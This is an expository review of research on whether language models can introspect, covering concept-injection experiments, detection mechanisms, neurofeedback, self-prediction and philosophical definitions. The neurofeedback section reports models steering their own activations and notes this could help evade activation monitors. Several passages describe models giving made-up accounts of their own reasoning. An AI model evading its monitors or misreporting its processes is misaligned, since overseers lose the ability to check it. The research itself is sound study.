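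*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites an example of the difficulty from Anthropic's research. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using several internal mechanisms, including one that responded to sums near 92. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described intermediate steps that it hadn't used. For another calculation, its description matched what the network had done. The researchers could tell which description was accurate only because they had examined the network. The experiments below all depend on a similar independent record of the model's internal state.

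### Concept injection

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic who first published this work in October 2025, obtained that record by creating the internal state. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for the same request with other words. Lindsey then added the resulting pattern, *v*, to the activations, *h*, while the model was answering a question that had nothing to do with bread:

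*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the injection. For example, if the lists had three numbers instead of thousands, adding 2 times a *v* of (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) to an *h* of (1.0, 0.5, −0.2) would give (1.4, 0.3, 0.6), where 2 is the value of α. The model's input text stays the same.

Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already started writing about bread, for example, could infer from its own text that the concept had been injected.

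Naming the concept is weaker evidence of introspection than detecting the injection, because adding the pattern for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" anyway. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, discuss a related worry raised by Morris and Plunkett, called causal bypassing, that an intervention might produce an accurate report without acting through the state the report describes. Detection is harder to explain this way, because the concept of bread doesn't suggest that someone has tampered with a network.

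Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey injected the concept at the best strength and in the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions that it would normally answer "no".

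Most trials still failed. When injected with "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths, the model wrote about the concept instead of reporting an injection. For example, a model injected with "vegetables" wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. When Lindsey left out the explanation of the experiment and asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. Even successful answers contained details that nobody could check, such as a claim that the thought felt like a whisper from outside.

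Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, but among the other models, performance had little to do with general capability. Versions Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals sometimes gave many false alarms, and models that had only been pretrained did no better with an injection than without one. Lindsey ran these tests before the release of Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so they don't show what current models can do.

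Lindsey also tested a more ordinary use of introspection, keeping track of which words are the model's own. Claude has some reason to do this, because users can write the start of its reply. Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, forced it to reply "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the pattern for bread while the model was reading the sentence, it more often claimed it had meant to say the word and invented a reason. Injecting the pattern after the forced reply had no such effect, so the model was evidently comparing the word with its earlier activations. The injection worked best in a different layer from the one in the first experiment. Lindsey concludes that models probably have several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to inspect themselves.

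### Where the ability comes from

Macar and colleagues used 500 concepts to look for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The table shows how often three versions of the model reported an injection.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining only | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Fully trained | 10.8% | 0% |
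| Fully trained, with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The pretrained model answers yes about as often whether or not there is anything to detect, so its answers carry no information. The fully trained model answers yes much less often but is right when it does. Removing its tendency to refuse raises its detection rate far more than its false alarm rate, which suggests that training had also taught it to deny having internal states.

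Macar and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B to find out which stage of training produced the ability to detect injections. After the model had learned to imitate good replies, it reported injections more often on trials without one than on trials with one. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better. When the researchers trained a copy on pairs with shuffled preferences, the ability almost disappeared. Reinforcement learning came later in OLMo's training, so rewards for correct answers did not create the ability in this model. Nobody trained the model to detect injections, and it is still unclear why learning from preferences has this side effect.

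Inside Gemma, the researchers found units called gates, which push the model towards answering "no". Many units in earlier layers respond to different kinds of disturbance, and together they reduce the gates' activity. When the researchers injected a concept but reset the gates to their usual activity, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' activity from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model falsely reported an injection up to 25 per cent of the time. The model's reports of injections therefore depend on an identifiable mechanism inside the network, which mimicry of human text doesn't explain.

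### Detecting a concept or sensing that something is unusual

Macar and colleagues found that detecting an injected concept and naming it rely on largely separate mechanisms. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reached a similar conclusion from the mistakes of two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In the layer where detection was best, Qwen reported 53.9 per cent of injections and Llama 31.7 per cent, with no false alarms from either. But neither named the right concept in more than 14 per cent of trials in any layer.

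When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. A mechanism with partial access to the concept should produce related guesses, such as "sea" for "ocean". "Apple" looks more like Qwen's default noun, since Qwen gives it a probability of 97 per cent when asked to "name a word" without any injection. Wrong guesses also came early, about 12 words into the answer, whereas right ones came as late as word 43 for some layers. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it detected injections almost as often but mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that the models can detect that something has happened but not what, and later identify the concept from the continuing injection.

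The detection rates are also somewhat inflated. In many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. In the other layers, it still said yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the real question, so Lederman and Mahowald think that some of the detection is genuine.

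Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs that a model can detect the content of an injected concept. They injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, and removed it before asking whether the model detected an injection. When they simply asked the question, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. After the model had read a document explaining how a network might detect an injection, the probability was 0.8 per cent without one and 39.9 per cent with one. In a separate test, they asked which of nine concepts they had injected and read the answer from a layer near the end of the network. In the best conditions, this answer carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. The model almost always identified "programming" correctly, but never "cats"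 or "bread".

Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting a concept makes it more probable for a while afterwards, so the model may choose "programming" from a list without having recognised anything. Other results from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that the signal is rather vague. The model did about as well when the prompt falsely stated that they had retrained its weights. Its accuracy was highest, at 84 per cent, when they asked only whether some concept seemed especially prominent and padded the prompt with meaningless filler. The document that helped Qwen lowered the accuracy of a large Llama model from 75 to 38 per cent.

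In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can distinguish an injection from any other oddity. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but they left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both passed the ordinary test, but they often labelled these trials as injections too. When the researchers added a third option, manipulation through the text, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues infer that the models may be reacting to irregularity in general.

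This undermines the claim that models detect injections specifically, but not necessarily the claim that they monitor themselves. A prompt about an obsession also changes a model's activations, so a model that reports something unusual may be right about its state and wrong only about the cause. Similarly, a person can know she is dizzy without knowing whether the cause is a fever or the motion of a boat. Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor might not know where its states come from. Their deeper objection is that a model might not need a monitor to detect injections. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations got too large would pass the test, but few people would call it introspection.

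Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this objection in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They disturbed the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B to identify the sentence. They also trained a simple classifier to identify it from the model's activations just before it answered.

| Stage of OLMo's training | Classifier | Model's own answer |
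|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | Not given |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing among the nine sentences would be right 11.1 per cent of the time. The disturbance leaves a trace that a simple classifier can detect even in a network with random weights, so a model doesn't need much insight into itself to report it. During training, the model learns to use the trace in its answer. The finished base model could do this without the preference training that Macar and colleagues found necessary, perhaps because choosing among nine sentences doesn't require it to overcome a habit of answering "no". Disturbing layer 6 instead of layer 0 reduced the model's accuracy to 37.7 per cent.

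In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal processing of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked each whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, practically the same as guessing. In the two models that Ferrara checked most carefully, a classifier could detect the alterations from the activations with 75 and 95.8 per cent accuracy, so the information was present even though the models' answers didn't reflect it. A model that Ferrara trained to report the alterations got every test trial right. One untrained model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it tended to state less confidence when altered, with an AUROC of 0.647. Ferrara concludes that current open models can't introspect on this kind of event. That is too broad, given the results from larger open models, but an ability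 seen in a few large models under favourable settings may still be absent elsewhere.

These experiments answer the mimicry argument in one narrow case. A model can't learn from any text whether researchers have altered its activations on a particular trial, so an accurate report must draw on the model's internal state and therefore meets the earlier condition about private information. But the reports mostly convey that something is unusual.

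### Neurofeedback

Li and colleagues adapted a technique for training people to influence their own brain activity. In one version, a person looks at frightening pictures while a computer turns her brain activity into a fear score. She sees the score and tries to lower it, using any mental strategy she likes.

For a language model, the researchers chose a direction in the network's activations, *w*. They then gave it sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour, averaged the activations for each sentence into a list, *h*, and calculated

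score = *h* · *w*.

They labelled each sentence 1 if its score was high and 0 if it was low. The model saw up to several hundred labelled sentences in its prompt, with no explanation of the labels, and had to label a new sentence. To do this by introspection, it would have to work out which feature of its own activity the labels corresponded to and then observe that feature.

Accuracy rose with the number of examples. Models did best when the direction corresponded to the difference between moral and immoral behaviour. They did less well on directions without an obvious meaning, and among these they did better on those along which their activations varied most. Even then, they fell well short of an ideal observer with full access to the activations. Li and colleagues conclude that models can report on only a small part of their internal activity, which they call a "metacognitive space".

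The models could also shift their activity. When the researchers told a model to imitate sentences with one of the labels, its score moved toward that label, again most strongly for the moral direction. Li and colleagues warn that such control could help a model evade safety systems that monitor its activations.

Singh and colleagues argue that none of this requires introspection. One of the moral sentences describes telling a crying baby that one loves her, and an immoral one describes telling her that one hates her. A model can use this difference in meaning to predict the labels without observing its own internal states. To test this, they shuffled the moral labels before using them to find a direction. The new direction was still a real feature of the network's activity, but it no longer matched anything a reader would recognise in the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to the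 level of always giving the more common label. For one of the directions without an obvious meaning, a simple classifier given only the words, before the network had processed them in context, did at least as well as the model.

Li and colleagues could reply that the shuffled direction lies outside the small space that models can report on. But if that space contains only directions that someone could infer from the sentences, the experiment gives no reason to think the model is observing itself. The same objection applies to control when the model writes its own sentence, because it can change its activations just by writing about something moral.

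To test whether models can control their internal states, Lindsey told them to copy out a sentence while "thinking about" something unrelated, such as aquariums. The internal pattern for aquariums was stronger than when Lindsey told them not to think about aquariums, though even then it often stayed above its normal level. In Opus 4.1 the pattern faded before the last layer, so it didn't affect what the model wrote. Lindsey suspects that models reuse the mechanism that lets them talk about a topic on request, and notes that this kind of control may not require introspection.

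### Whether a model can predict itself better than others can

Researchers can also look for introspection without manipulating a network's activations, by comparing how well a model and an outside observer predict the model's behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as what the third letter of their reply to a given prompt would be. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour, and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same examples. The first model was more accurate, which suggests that it drew on knowledge beyond those examples. This advantage held only for fairly simple tasks.

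Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally what it would reply and then reading off the third letter. A commenter in the online discussion *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* described the same process more sceptically, saying the model has merely learned to treat the question as "What is the third letter of the answer to this prompt?", which isn't a question about the model. Singh and colleagues take a similar view. In their terms, simulation gives the model access that an outsider lacks, but it doesn't require the model to represent its own states.

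Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, where a model's token probabilities provide a record of what it has learned. For example, a model may give a higher probability to "the keys are on the table" than to "the keys is on the table". If the model introspects, its answer about which sentence is grammatical should match its own probabilities more closely than it matches another model's. Van Duijn and colleagues report that the models' answers did not show this pattern.

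Song, Hu and Mahowald also offer an explanation of Binder and colleagues' result. Two models trained on different data will behave differently, and a model may predict its own behavior better than the other model does only because it is more similar to itself. A person can guess what her identical twin would order by thinking about what she would like. Her guess relies on their similarity and would be just as good if she had no insight into her own mind.

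The studies differ in at least two other ways that could explain the conflict. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behavior, while Song, Hu and Mahowald didn't. A model can also simulate a short reply by starting to produce it, but it has no equally easy way to read the probability it would give to a whole sentence. Both results could be right if models can learn to predict their own replies but don't automatically have access to their own probabilities.

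Researchers could test this by making two copies of one model, giving each slightly different habits, and training each to predict both itself and the other. If each copy still predicted itself better in cases where the two behave differently, general similarity couldn't be the reason. Guo, Ruis and colleagues report a related result in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained models on explanations of how similar models behave, and the trained models often explained their own current behaviour more faithfully than the behaviour of the models they had learned from. This happened only when the explanations stayed close enough to the model's own behaviour, which suggests that training can tie a model's self-descriptions to its actual behaviour, but only from some starting points.

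Plunkett and colleagues took a different precaution against mimicry. They trained GPT-4o to make choices using random weights for different features, such as how much the size of a flat should count against its price. The model later reported the weights fairly accurately without seeing its own choices. Because the weights were random, it couldn't have learned them from human text. But it may have stored them as a fact about itself during training, much as a person remembers that she is afraid of heights, and reported that fact without observing how it made each choice.

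### How much access introspection requires

Researchers disagree about these experiments partly because they disagree about what "introspection" means. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), whose definition Lindsey quotes, call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Suppose a developer sets a model to choose its words more randomly than usual, and the model correctly concludes from its own erratic prose that the setting is high. This counts as introspection under Comsa and Shanahan's definition because the setting caused the prose that led to the conclusion.

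Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald think that this makes introspection too easy, because anyone else could read the prose and draw the same conclusion. They require introspection to be more reliable than any method that an outsider without special knowledge could use at equal or lower computational cost. Singh and colleagues agree that such privileged access is necessary, but add that the report must come from a representation *of* the state, in the way that some computer programs can obtain a description of their own variables as well as use them.

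| Case | Causal link from state to report | Access that an outsider lacks | Representation of its own state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers a setting from its own prose | Yes | No | Not shown |
| Detects an injected concept | Yes | Yes | Unsettled |
| Predicts its own replies | Yes | Disputed | Not needed if it simulates |
| Labels sentences in neurofeedback | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

The requirement of privileged access is more useful for assessing self-monitoring. If an outsider can do as well from the text, users learn nothing from the model's report that they couldn't have found out without it. The report must still be causally linked to the internal state. If a model's self-description is accurate only because developers trained the model to give it, the description would stay the same if the internal state changed.

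The third condition is harder to justify as a general requirement, because it excludes reports that are accurate, private and caused by the state they describe. It is reasonable for the stronger claim that models inspect their own thoughts, which is how many readers understand phrases like "introspective awareness". Lindsey's criteria include a similar condition, and Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence that it is met. The gates in Gemma don't show whether it is met, since they might represent that the network is in an unusual state or might just respond to that state. Carruthers and Proust disagreed about much the same question in monkeys.

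### Whether confabulation disqualifies machines

Critics often point out that models make up explanations of their behaviour, but people do this too. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some scholars regard human introspection as an elaborate illusion. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often give plausible but mistaken accounts of why they acted as they did. In later experiments, people sometimes failed to notice that someone had swapped what they had chosen for something else. Opus 4.1 did something similar when it invented a reason for a word that Lindsey had inserted into its response.

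In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Carruthers generalizes from such findings, arguing that people have no direct view of their own thoughts and decisions. They interpret themselves the way they interpret others, and the result feels direct because they don't notice that they are interpreting. On this account, a confabulation is an ordinary interpretation that is wrong.

If Carruthers is right, confabulation alone can't disqualify machines, because it would disqualify people too. His view would also make Lederman and Mahowald's results look less strange. They compare their models to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which people really do detect that something has happened but make up a story about it afterwards.

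However, this argument removes an objection but does not show that machines know themselves. In Carruthers's account, people interpret evidence that includes their own inner speech, mental images and feelings, which nobody else can observe. A language model's nearest equivalent is its reasoning trace, which anyone with access can read and which can leave out what determined the answer. A model that interprets only its trace therefore has no advantage over a careful reader, though it would have one if it could also use signals such as the one that reveals an injection. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that models could more easily meet an interpretive standard of self-knowledge, but say they are criticizing the claim that models have a special capacity to inspect themselves.

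Some philosophers connect this question with consciousness. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the system that has it also represents itself as having it. If such a theory were correct, a model that represented its own states would meet at least one condition for consciousness, and on some versions that condition might be sufficient. But a model's ability to detect and report a disturbance doesn't establish that it has the kind of representation these theories require, and the theories are disputed. Other theories tie consciousness to biology or to how information flows through a system, so the significance of a successful report depends on the theory. Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from the injection experiments, and Lederman and Mahowald take no position on whether their findings show the kind of representation that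 higher-order theories require.
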